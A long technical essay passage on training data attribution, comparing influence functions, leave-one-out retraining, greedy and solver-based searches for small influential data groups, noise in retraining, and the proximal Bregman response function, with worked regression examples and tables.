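Many safety questions are about a threshold, such as whether a load exceeds the strength of a beam. Engineers define a function g that is positive while the structure holds and zero or negative when it fails. Suppose the only uncertain input, u, has a standard normal distribution and the structure fails when u reaches 3, so the probability of failure is 0.00135. An engineer could write g = 3 − u or g = 27 − u³, since both reach zero at u = 3. Linearizing at the mean, u = 0, gives the right probability for the first function. For the second, the slope at u = 0 is zero, so the linear approximation stays at 27 and failure appears impossible.

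The first-order reliability method (FORM) avoids this problem by linearizing where failure occurs. It transforms the inputs into independent standard normal variables and searches for the failing combination closest to the origin, called the most probable failure point or design point. It then replaces the true failure surface with a flat one that touches it at this point. The estimated failure probability is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β, where β is the distance from the origin to the design point. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) explains that the second-order method (SORM) fits a curved surface at the same point.

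*FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a two-input case where failure occurs when u₂ + 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)² reaches 5. The failure surface is a parabola with a design point on each side. The paper gives the last two figures below, and the first two follow from its formulas.

| Method | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Linearize at the mean inputs | 0.0000003 |
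| Linearize at the nearest design point | 0.0018 |
| Linearize at both design points | 0.00282 |
| Monte Carlo with 100 million samples | 0.00302 |

Linearizing at the mean gives a failure probability about 9,000 times too small. Linearizing at both design points reduces the error to 7%, but using only the first would miss about 40% of the failures. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar error on another problem, where the first-order reliability method (FORM) gave 0.00307 and Monte Carlo gave 0.00287. It warns that FORM loses accuracy when the failure surface curves strongly near the design point.

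For a retrained model, the failure surface would be the boundary between training sets that produce the harmful answer and training sets that don't. If the experimenter includes each group independently with the same probability, above ½, the most probable training set on the far side of the boundary is the one missing the fewest groups. The design point therefore corresponds to the smallest set of groups whose joint removal changes whether the model gives the harmful answer. FORM corresponds to retraining without those groups and computing influence functions at the new model.

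This would have helped in the example of the 1,000 documents that each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a harmful answer. At the original model, each document has a score of 0.000066 on the probability scale. A model retrained without 500 of them has log-odds of 0, and each remaining document has a score of 0.0025, nearly 40 times as large. The new scores predict that removing 50 more documents will lower the probability to 0.375, and it actually falls to 0.378. The original scores predict 0.96.

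FORM usually finds the design point by repeatedly linearizing g and moving to a new point, which took six or seven rounds in the geotechnical examples. With a retrained model, each round would require at least one training run. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) points out that the search relies on g decreasing toward the most central failure point. When g doesn't, the search can fail for training data as it does in engineering. With two redundant groups, both scores are zero at the full dataset, so the search has no direction to follow. With two complementary groups, there are two design points, because removing either group is enough to cause failure.

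### Testing a surrogate on held-out runs

When a simulator is too slow for Monte Carlo, engineers fit an emulator, or surrogate, to a limited number of runs and test it on runs they didn't use for fitting. A datamodel is a surrogate in this sense. A set of influence functions is a more extreme one, since it comes from the slopes at a single point.

The LDS is also a test on held-out runs, but it compares only ranks. A stricter measure is the share of variance explained,

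1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

If every prediction is half the actual change, as with random halves of the 100 numbers, the correlation is 1 but the share of variance explained is 0.75. If every prediction is a tenth of the actual change, the share falls to 0.19. Reporting this share alongside the LDS would show whether the scores can predict the sizes of the changes as well as their order.

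How accurate a surrogate must be depends on the question. Sudret reports that second-degree polynomials usually give fair estimates of a mean and variance, but third-degree terms are necessary for failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000. He also warns that even a carefully fitted surrogate is not guaranteed to give a failure probability close to the true one. The held-out runs therefore need to resemble the intended use. An auditor who wants to know the effect of removing all the documents on one topic should hold out some runs that remove whole topics, because random subsets almost never remove a whole topic.

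When a surrogate is unreliable, Sudret uses it only to choose which simulations to run. In importance sampling, the engineer draws most of the inputs from the region where the surrogate predicts failure and runs the real simulator on them. The engineer then weights each result by the input's original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme. A poor surrogate makes the weighted average noisier, but it is still correct on average as long as the scheme can reach every kind of failure. Attribution scores could similarly be used to choose which joint removals of training data to test, and retraining would then measure their effects.

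### How noise limits a correlation

Sudret assumes that running the simulator twice on the same inputs gives exactly the same output. Retraining with a new random seed does not. Let F(S) be the average result of training on the dataset S, and let ε be the deviation of one run from that average. Since ε averages to zero for every S, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(result) = σ_F² + σ_ε².

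The first part comes from the choice of data and the second from the seed. Averaging R runs per dataset reduces the second part to σ_ε²/R.

Now let G(S) be the prediction of any attribution method. The noise is unrelated to the prediction, so it leaves the covariance of prediction and result unchanged but inflates the variance of the result. If ρ is the correlation between G and the noise-free F, the measured correlation is

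ρ / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

This is the effect of noise on the LDS described earlier, which Vary and colleagues trace to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Setting ρ = 1 gives the ceiling for a perfect predictor, shown here at their median values of λ for three standard tests:

| Test | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
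| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT language model on question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An LDS of 0.45 from single runs would therefore be close to perfect on CIFAR-10 but mediocre on GPT-2. The ceiling doesn't apply when the experimenter fixes the seed and data order for both the scores and the retraining, because the randomness in training is then the same for both.

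Removing the bias by averaging over many runs takes a lot of compute. Vary and colleagues instead train two models per subset. Half the squared difference between the two results, averaged over subsets, estimates the noise variance σ_ε². Subtracting half of this estimate from the variance of the two-run averages gives an estimate of σ_F², the variance between subsets without noise, which they use to compute the noise-free correlation. On CIFAR-10, this correction removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging 20 runs per subset. It makes comparisons of attribution methods fairer, but the outcome of a single training run remains just as hard to predict.

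### How many runs a removal effect needs

To measure a removal effect, an experimenter trains n models on the full data and n without the group, and subtracts the averages. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2σ² / (standard error)².

Suppose removing some training data lowers the rate of harmful answers by two percentage points (0.02), and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.03. A standard error of 0.01 for the measured effect requires 18 runs per arm (2 × 0.0009/0.0001), or 36 in total. With one run per arm, the standard error would be 0.042, and the measured effect would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

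With 18 runs per arm, the effect is two standard errors from zero, so an experiment would detect it at the usual 5% significance level only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 36 runs per arm, and an effect ten times smaller needs 100 times as many runs. Measuring an interaction also takes more runs because it requires four arms: both groups present, each absent on its own, and both absent. A standard error of 0.01 on the interaction takes 36 runs per arm, or 144 in total.

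This kind of noise can change the result of a safety comparison. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning. In one test, the first method had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, while the second stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. The first method therefore looked better with the first seed and worse with the other two. If both arms of a removal experiment varied as much as the first method did, estimating the effect with a standard error of 5 points would take about 18 runs per arm.

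Sharing seeds between the arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two runs in each pair share starting parameters and example order, and their results have a correlation of c, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − c. At c = 0.5, 9 pairs would replace 18 runs per arm. Pairing helps only if the two runs stay similar after the data change.

Large language models are too expensive to retrain many times, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints of one training run. A high value is a useful warning sign, but a low one can't rule out large differences between runs, because the checkpoints share the same starting parameters and most of their training history.

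Leave-one-out scores got a bad reputation because small effects take many training runs to measure. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images. They left out each training image in turn, using ten random initializations and the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether its effect on each test image differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the examples varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting parameters caused much of the noise. They recommended trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test images whose effect is large compared with the noise.

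These datasets were tiny, so a single image was a much larger share of the data than in practice. But a high p-value means only that the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) similarly found that the LDS drops sharply when each test subset leaves out only one example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret such results differently. They argue that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy", and that a low correlation with noisy retraining results doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

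The effect of removing one training example may be too small to measure, even though the linear approximation is accurate at that scale. Removing a large group produces a measurable effect, but curvature and interactions matter most for large groups. A good test of linear scores therefore uses several group sizes, with more runs for the smaller groups, and reports the size at which the predictions start to fail.

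### Data that change the spread of outcomes

Averaging over seeds can also hide an effect. Suppose every model trained on the full data gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts. When a certain group of documents is left out of training, nine runs in ten have a rate of 0% and the tenth has a rate of 50%. The average is still 5%, so the removal effect is zero. But the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 15 percentage points, and a developer who trains only one model has a 10% chance of getting one with the 50% rate.

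Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the study of such changes distributional training data attribution. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution. One can measure the change in its mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

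The three measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the greatest effect on the mean. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal should reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining without those images confirmed this.

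Their method trains several models on the full data and uses each model's gradients and Hessian to estimate how its parameters would shift without the example. It then compares the distribution of shifted models with the original one. They prove that, under certain smoothness and convergence conditions, differentiating through a long training run gives the same shift as an influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The result holds even if the loss has more than one minimum, which helps justify using influence functions for neural networks. But each shift is still a linear extrapolation, so the method has the same errors as influence functions for large groups of examples. It also can't represent a run that would move to a different valley of the loss when the data change.

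The standard LDS evaluates only changes in the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed versions that rank subsets by their effect on the variance or the Wasserstein distance, and found that the rankings differ. But measuring changes in spread takes many runs. With 18 runs per arm and roughly normal results, each arm's estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 17%, so a 25% increase would be hard to detect. In the harmful-answers example, there is a 15% chance that none of the 18 models trained without the documents would be bad.

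## Can linear scores find the few examples whose removal changes a conclusion?

The tests described so far start with a given group of examples and compare the predicted effect of removing it with the actual effect. Researchers can also use attribution scores to search for the worst case, the group of a given size whose removal changes the result most. An auditor might do this to learn whether a model passes a safety test only because of some 1% of its training data, and an economist might do it to learn whether a finding about loans depends on a few households.

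Trying every group takes too long. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that checking every group of four in a dataset of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Using a linear estimate to search for the most influential group is also harder than using it to predict the effect of a given group. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten among 1,000 data points. If the estimate is badly wrong for one group in a trillion, it is badly wrong for about 260 billion groups, and a test on random groups will almost certainly miss all of them. The most influential group has a good chance of being among them, because its effect may come from a large interaction between its points, which a linear estimate ignores.

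### Sorting the scores and refitting once

The most direct method is the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), from Broderick and her co-authors. It computes an influence function for every data point, sorts the points by the resulting scores, and adds up the most extreme scores until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The analyst then refits the model once without those points.

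One well-known example is a randomized trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profits was −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so it was not statistically significant. Based on one household's linear score, removing that household would raise the estimate by $4.95, to $0.40, and refitting without it gave $0.4. Removing 15 households gave a statistically significant benefit of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55. The linear estimate worked well here because each household's leverage was tiny. With a single yes-or-no treatment, a household's leverage is 1 divided by the number of households in its arm of the trial.

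Results this fragile are not necessarily mistakes. Broderick and colleagues show that the predicted worst-case change is a noise level multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the share of data removed. The noise level is the standard error times √N, where N is the number of data points. For normally distributed scores, removing 1% of the data gives a factor of 0.0266. So an effect of 0.02 times the noise level, measured on a million people, would be 20 standard errors from zero, yet removing the right 1% would reverse its sign. More data would shrink the standard error without reducing this sensitivity. They recommend treating such a result as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, not discarding it.

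If refitting without the suggested points changes the conclusion, then those points are a small group that reverses it, however crude the approximation that found them. If the conclusion doesn't change, another small group might still reverse it. Broderick and colleagues were more optimistic about this second case, arguing that if a small enough group existed, "the linear approximation would have discovered it".

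### Three regressions where the search fails

Huang, Broderick and colleagues found counterexamples in regressions with a single input. They compared scoring points by influence function with scoring them by the exact effect of removing each point alone. They also compared taking the whole group from a single ranking with greedy removal, which deletes the top point, refits, rescores the rest and repeats.

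They also tested optimization programs that look for the smallest group of examples whose removal reverses a coefficient's sign. NetApprox solves the problem for a grid of candidate coefficients. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) uses the commercial solver Gurobi, which can start from scratch or from the solution of an easier problem that allows fractional weights (a warm start).

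In the table, a method passes if refitting without its suggested group, of at most the allowed size, reverses the sign of the slope.

| Method | One outlier | Simpson's paradox | Poor conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, single ranking (AMIP) | failed | failed | failed |
| Exact single removals, single ranking | passed | failed | failed |
| Influence functions, greedy | failed | passed | passed |
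| Exact single removals, greedy | passed | passed | passed |
| NetApprox | passed | passed | passed |
| Gurobi from scratch | failed | failed | failed |
| Gurobi with a warm start | passed | passed | passed |

The one-outlier case has 1,000 ordinary points with a slope of −1 and a single outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. Removing the outlier changes the fitted slope from about +1 to −1. The outlier pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so its error is tiny and its leverage is almost 1. The influence function therefore predicts a change of 0.000000002, about a billion times too small, and gives an ordinary point a higher score. Scoring each point by the exact effect of removing it corrects for leverage and finds the outlier. The failure requires a very distant point, such as a data-entry error. With the outlier at x = y = 100, the predicted change was still 11 times too small, but the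 outlier had the highest score, so refitting without it would have exposed the problem.

In the Simpson's paradox case, 1,000 points near x = 0 and ten points near x = 25 each have a slope of −1, but the second cluster has much higher y values. A line fitted to all the data therefore slopes upward, at 0.52. This slope and the one in the next case are for fits without an intercept. Removing the ten distant points, 1% of the data, changes the slope to −0.99. Both single-ranking methods instead selected eight of the ten plus two ordinary points. They predicted that removing these would give a slope of about 0.46, and refitting gave 0.28, so both the predicted and actual slopes were still positive.

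The ten distant points are masking one another. The effect is easy to calculate if all of them sit at their average position, x = 25 and y = 15:

| Distant points remaining | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

The first removal lowers the slope by less than 0.01 and the last lowers it by 1.14. A single ranking measures each point's effect with the other nine still in the data. It can also give a distant point a score of the wrong sign if the point lies just below the fitted line, which is probably why it missed two of the ten. Greedy removal succeeds because each refit updates the scores. As distant points are removed, the remaining ones gain leverage and the line falls further below them, so their scores rise.

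The poorly conditioned case has 1,000 points with almost no spread in x and no trend, plus ten points near x = −1 with much lower y values. The slope is 7.40 with all the data and −1.04 without the ten. The single-ranking methods predicted that removing their chosen points would lower the slope to about 6.6, and a refit without those points gave 5.4. Gurobi, starting from scratch, returned a solution that removed 1,001 of the 1,010 points. The ten points supplied nearly all the evidence for a positive slope, but the other 1,000 provide little evidence for a negative one, because −1.04 is only about one standard error from zero.

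Similar failures occurred in real data. In a gene-expression dataset of 65,539 points, removing 172 changed a slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The single-ranking methods removed 656 points and lowered it only to 0.355. In a dataset of bird measurements, where one bird out of about 130 determined the sign of a coefficient, NetApprox and both versions of Gurobi failed. Greedy removal with exact effects was the only method that passed every test. Huang and colleagues point out that a scatter plot would have exposed the points the other methods missed, but that check isn't available for a model with millions of parameters.

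### Two points whose separate effects vanish

One might hope to fix the search by measuring every single removal exactly. Huang and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 shows that this can fail with only two influential points. Put both at x = y = λ in a regression through the origin. Let S be the sum of x² over the other points and T the sum of xy, so that the slope without the pair is T/S. Adding up the exact effects of removing each distant point alone gives a fall in slope of

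2λ²(S − T) / [(S + λ²)(S + 2λ²)],

which shrinks to zero as λ grows. But the effect of removing both approaches 1 − T/S. The result still holds if one point lies a fixed distance above the other, because the extra terms in the two single effects cancel.

With S = 1 and T = −1, the other points have a slope of −1:

| λ | Slope with all the data | Sum of the two single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
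| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 2.00 |

Either point alone can keep the fitted line in place, so the two are redundant. The farther out they are, the less the line moves when only one is removed. Even exact, noise-free leave-one-out retraining would rank both points near the bottom, although together they determine the sign of the slope.

### Where greedy removal also fails

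Hu and colleagues prove that a single ranking can fail in linear regression, even when it uses the exact effect of removing each example alone. The cause can be either cancellation or what they call amplification, which is the kind of interaction in the pair above.

Greedy removal handles cancellation better. After deleting the top point and refitting, it gives a negative score to any point whose removal would now undo the change. Hu and colleagues prove that, in the family of regressions they study, greedy removal finds the worst pair if that pair includes the most influential single point. Amplification can make the worst pair exclude that point, and greedy removal then misses the pair because it never reverses an earlier choice.

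A small change to the example with λ = 10 shows how greedy removal can miss the best pair. Suppose one of the other points lies at x = 0.5, y = 6. Removing it lowers the slope by 0.014, compared with 0.010 for either distant point, so greedy removal takes it first. If only two removals are allowed, the slope ends at 0.95, although removing the two distant points would have made it −1. A third greedy removal would reverse the sign. For many purposes, finding three points instead of two is good enough because, as Huang and colleagues observe, an analyst who would worry about two decisive points in 10,000 would also worry about three.

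Larger clumps of similar points cause more serious failures. Huang and colleagues constructed a dataset with 1,000 points at x = 0 and ten nearly identical points at about x = −1, and both greedy methods failed on it. Because the ten points are redundant, the greedy methods remove ordinary points instead. Huang and colleagues regard this arrangement as adversarial and found no realistic dataset on which greedy removal with exact effects failed. Tight clumps are less unusual in the training data of language models, which often contains near copies, and an attacker could also plant them.

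Hu and colleagues also compared greedy removal with a single ranking on a regression predicting concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Greedy removal found groups with larger average effects at every group size they tried. That makes it the better search of the two, but we can't tell from this comparison how close either method came to the true worst case.

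The other obstacle is computing time. For a regression with 75,000 data points and 50 inputs, greedy removal of 1% of the data took 76 seconds, while a single ranking by influence functions took 0.03 seconds. For a neural network, each step requires retraining, and Hu and colleagues had to approximate the procedure even for their small network.

### Proving that no small group exists

Finding a group whose removal reverses a conclusion sets an upper limit on how many removals are needed. Showing that the conclusion is robust requires a lower limit, which means proving that no group below a certain size would reverse it. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that had treated an upper limit as a lower one. One, on incarceration in the American South, used AMIP's software and reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change its result, but Gurobi found a group of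 less than 6% that would change it. Another, on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, reported 5%, and Gurobi found about 3%.

For some simple designs, an exact answer is easy to compute. If the only input is a yes-or-no treatment and the estimated effect is positive, the removals that lower it most are the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest. An algorithm only has to try each way of splitting the removals between the two groups. Freund and Hopkins used this method to find exact answers for seven microcredit trials.

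More general certificates put a limit on how much any group could change the result. In one that Freund and Hopkins use, removing a fraction ε of the data changes a coefficient by at most

K√ε / (1 − √(Cε)), as long as Cε is below 1.

K depends on the size of the errors and on how precisely the data determine the coefficient. C measures how much a few points dominate the spread of the inputs in some direction. With one normally distributed input and no intercept, C is 3, so at 1% removal the denominator is 0.83 and the limit is about 1.2 times K√ε. For the Simpson's paradox data, C is about 93 and the denominator is 0.04, so the limit is 26 times K√ε. The linear estimate understates the effect of removing all ten distant points by roughly the same factor. The certificate is therefore weakest when masking is possible, as it should be. On simulated data with four inputs, this approach proved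 that reversing a coefficient would require removing at least 10% of the points, but it gave no improvement on real datasets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, obtained useful limits on real data with two algorithms, ACRE and OHARE. These separate the linear part of a removal's effect from the higher-order part and bound how large each could be over all groups of a given size. OHARE also handles inputs that encode categories, such as countries. It produced these results for three of the 14 regressions they audited:

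| Regression | Data points | Proven minimum number of removals | Smallest group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships and reported growth | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico (one of six) | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Medicaid in Oregon, self-rated health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |

The cash-transfer answer is exact. For the growth study, the true minimum is between 0.7% and 2.8% of the data, so the conclusion is less robust than the published figure of 5% suggests, but it doesn't depend on a handful of observations. The limits hold for any dataset, but they are guaranteed to be close together only under assumptions about how the data were generated. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), a theoretical analysis of least squares, calls it an open question whether ACRE's limits stay tight when a regression is not robust, which is when an auditor would most want a precise answer.

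No comparable certificate is available for a large neural network trained in the usual way. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe least squares as a stepping stone toward such models, but their method relies on an exact formula for the effect of joint removal, and networks have no such formula. A certificate for a network would have to bound how much the curvature changes between the old and new parameters, and show that both lie in the same valley of the loss. Broderick and colleagues prove an error bound for a broad class of smooth models, but they don't expect its constants to be useful in practice, and the bound may apply only to removals smaller than a single data point.

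The problem also gets harder to compute as datasets and models grow. Freund and Hopkins cite a proof that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the worst-case time to find an exact answer for least squares grows as the number of data points raised to a power proportional to the number of parameters. ACRE and OHARE avoid this by computing looser bounds, but they store three matrices with an entry for every pair of examples. For a million training examples, each matrix would take about 8 terabytes.

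Confirming that removing a flagged group changes the conclusion is also harder for a network than for a regression, because results vary between training runs and a single refit may not be enough. The confirming runs should use new random seeds, since a search by retraining tends to favor groups that looked influential by luck. Extra seeds help much less when a search finds nothing. They give more precise estimates of the effects of the groups it tried, but they don't test a masked group that never ranked high enough to be tried.

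## Are failures in neural networks caused by nonlinearity?

In the regressions above, linear scores fail because the effect of removing data is not a linear function of the data's weights. Influence functions also predict retraining poorly in many neural networks, and nonlinearity is a common explanation. But the derivative may also be wrong, either because real training breaks the formula's assumptions or because software only approximates the inverse Hessian. Or researchers may be comparing the score with an experiment that measures something else. The cause matters because a better algorithm can fix a wrong derivative but can't make a correct one accurate for removals that are too large for a linear approximation.

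### A dispute about fragile scores

In the logistic regressions of Koh and colleagues, linear scores ranked groups of training examples well but mostly understated their effects. The Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the group, came close to the actual effects, with somewhat more error on a dataset of hospital patients. So most of the linear scores' error came from holding the curvature fixed, which ignores nonlinearity in the data weights.

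Neural networks gave worse results. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared scores with the actual effects of removing single examples. They started with the Iris dataset, 150 flowers described by four measurements each, because the network could be small enough to invert its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layers grew from 8 units to 50, and was lower in deeper networks. Replacing the exact inverse with the usual iterative approximation made little difference on Iris, so the approximation was not the main problem there.

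They then tested image classifiers by removing, one at a time, the 40 training images with the highest scores. They used two test images from each dataset, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
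|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Weight decay didn't reliably help. For the same high-loss image on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it. Basu and colleagues thought correlations fell in deeper networks partly because stronger curvature makes a Taylor approximation less accurate. On Iris, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian did rise with depth.

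On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but a control experiment makes that result hard to interpret. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Their retraining runs also lasted two extra epochs, so a change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

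Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue still rose with both, so on Iris at least, stronger curvature was not associated with worse correlations. On larger datasets they too found poor correlations, except in a small fully connected network on MNIST. They attributed this to the validation procedure. While one MNIST network was retraining, its test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that it had left its original minimum. They also showed two sets of predictions with the same rank correlation of 0.85, only one of which matched the true effects up to a constant factor. Their results are good evidence against a simple rule that deeper networks have worse correlations, but they say they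 couldn't determine exactly where the validation fails.

### Five differences between a score and a retrained model

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) builds a chain of training problems from ordinary retraining to the computed score. Each problem changes one thing about the previous one, so the distance between the two measures how much that change contributes to the gap between retraining and the score.

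The first change is where retraining starts. Ordinary retraining is a cold start from the original random parameters. An influence function describes how an existing solution moves, so it is closer to a warm start, which continues from the trained parameters. The two can end in different places when many parameter settings fit the remaining data equally well. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, and two training examples with losses ½(a + b − 2)² and ½(a − 2)². Training on both examples gives a = 2 and b = 0. Without the second example, gradient descent from the original parameters reaches a = 1 and b = 1, so removing the example changes a by −1. Gradient descent from the trained parameters changes nothing, because the remaining loss is already zero. The influence function is also zero. Bae and colleagues call the difference between cold-start and warm-start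 retraining the warm-start gap.

The proximity gap comes from damping. A network's Hessian often has directions with zero or negative curvature, so it may have no usable inverse. Damping, the standard fix, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. This multiplies the predicted movement in a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.001, 99% of the movement remains in a direction with curvature 0.1, but only 1% remains in a direction with curvature 0.00001.

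The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In the earlier example of 100 numbers with an average of 50, suppose training stops at θ = 49. If we delete the number 149 and continue training to the minimum, θ ends at the new average, which is also 49. The deletion seems to have no effect because it moves the minimum from θ = 50 to θ = 49, which cancels the increase of 1 that the extra training would have caused. The influence function at θ = 49 correctly predicts the deletion's effect on the minimum, (49 − 149)/100 = −1.

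The remaining two are errors in the calculation. Linearization error is what a first-order approximation leaves out once the first three changes have been made. Solver error arises because an iterative method applies the inverse Hessian only approximately.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how far apart the outputs of neighboring models in the chain were on the training data. These are some of the average distances:

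| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

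In the transformer, linearization accounts for 3% of the summed distances and the solver for 2%. In the other networks both are close to zero. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate a different quantity from the one that retraining measures.

This is strong evidence about single examples, but it understates the role of nonlinearity in general because deleting one example is the smallest possible removal. Deleting larger shares of the digits sharply increased both the linearization error and the warm-start gap.

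The order of the chain also matters, because some nonlinearity is included in the gaps before linearization. The earlier changes keep the model close to its old parameters and predictions, and a model that hardly moves is easy to approximate linearly. In the two-parameter example, training to convergence gives a = 2 for any positive weight on the second example, and a = 1 only when the weight is zero. This jump is an extreme nonlinearity in the data weights, but it appears in the decomposition as a warm-start gap.

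Their results on network size also differ from those of Basu and colleagues. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, and depth had no strong relationship with any of the five components. In both papers, stronger weight decay brought scores closer to the results of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues named the training problem that influence functions approximate well the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a deleted example k, it finds the parameters θ that minimize

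(1/N) × [D₁(θ) + … + D_N(θ)] − (1/N) × ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and θˢ is the trained model's parameters. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on example i. It measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent line at the old output. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions.

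The first term keeps the model's predictions as they were, the second raises the loss on example k, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. The PBRF therefore describes how this trained model would change if we raised its loss on one example while otherwise changing its predictions and parameters as little as possible. Retraining instead gives the model we would have had without the example.

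In the example of the 100 numbers, with training stopped at 49 and no damping, the PBRF moves θ to 47.99, a change of −1.01. The influence function gives −1.00. Both describe the effect of the deletion correctly, while continued training would suggest that the deletion has no effect.

For image classifiers trained on a tenth of MNIST, influence functions had these ordinary correlations with the change in test loss under each procedure:

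| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are consistent with no relationship, so the differences among the retraining columns mean little. The high PBRF correlations are far outside that range. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 for LeNet to 0.99.

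Whether the PBRF is an acceptable substitute for retraining depends on the use. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images. Checking the images in order of either PBRF or influence score would have found over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of images. But even a correct PBRF isn't enough for a developer to determine whether a model trained without certain documents would still give harmful answers.

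Researchers can remove much of the non-convergence problem from the retraining experiment itself. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same trained model, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. This raised the correlation between influence scores and measured effects on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Continued training without the example | Difference between two continued runs |
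|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Building energy use | 0.44 | 0.92 |
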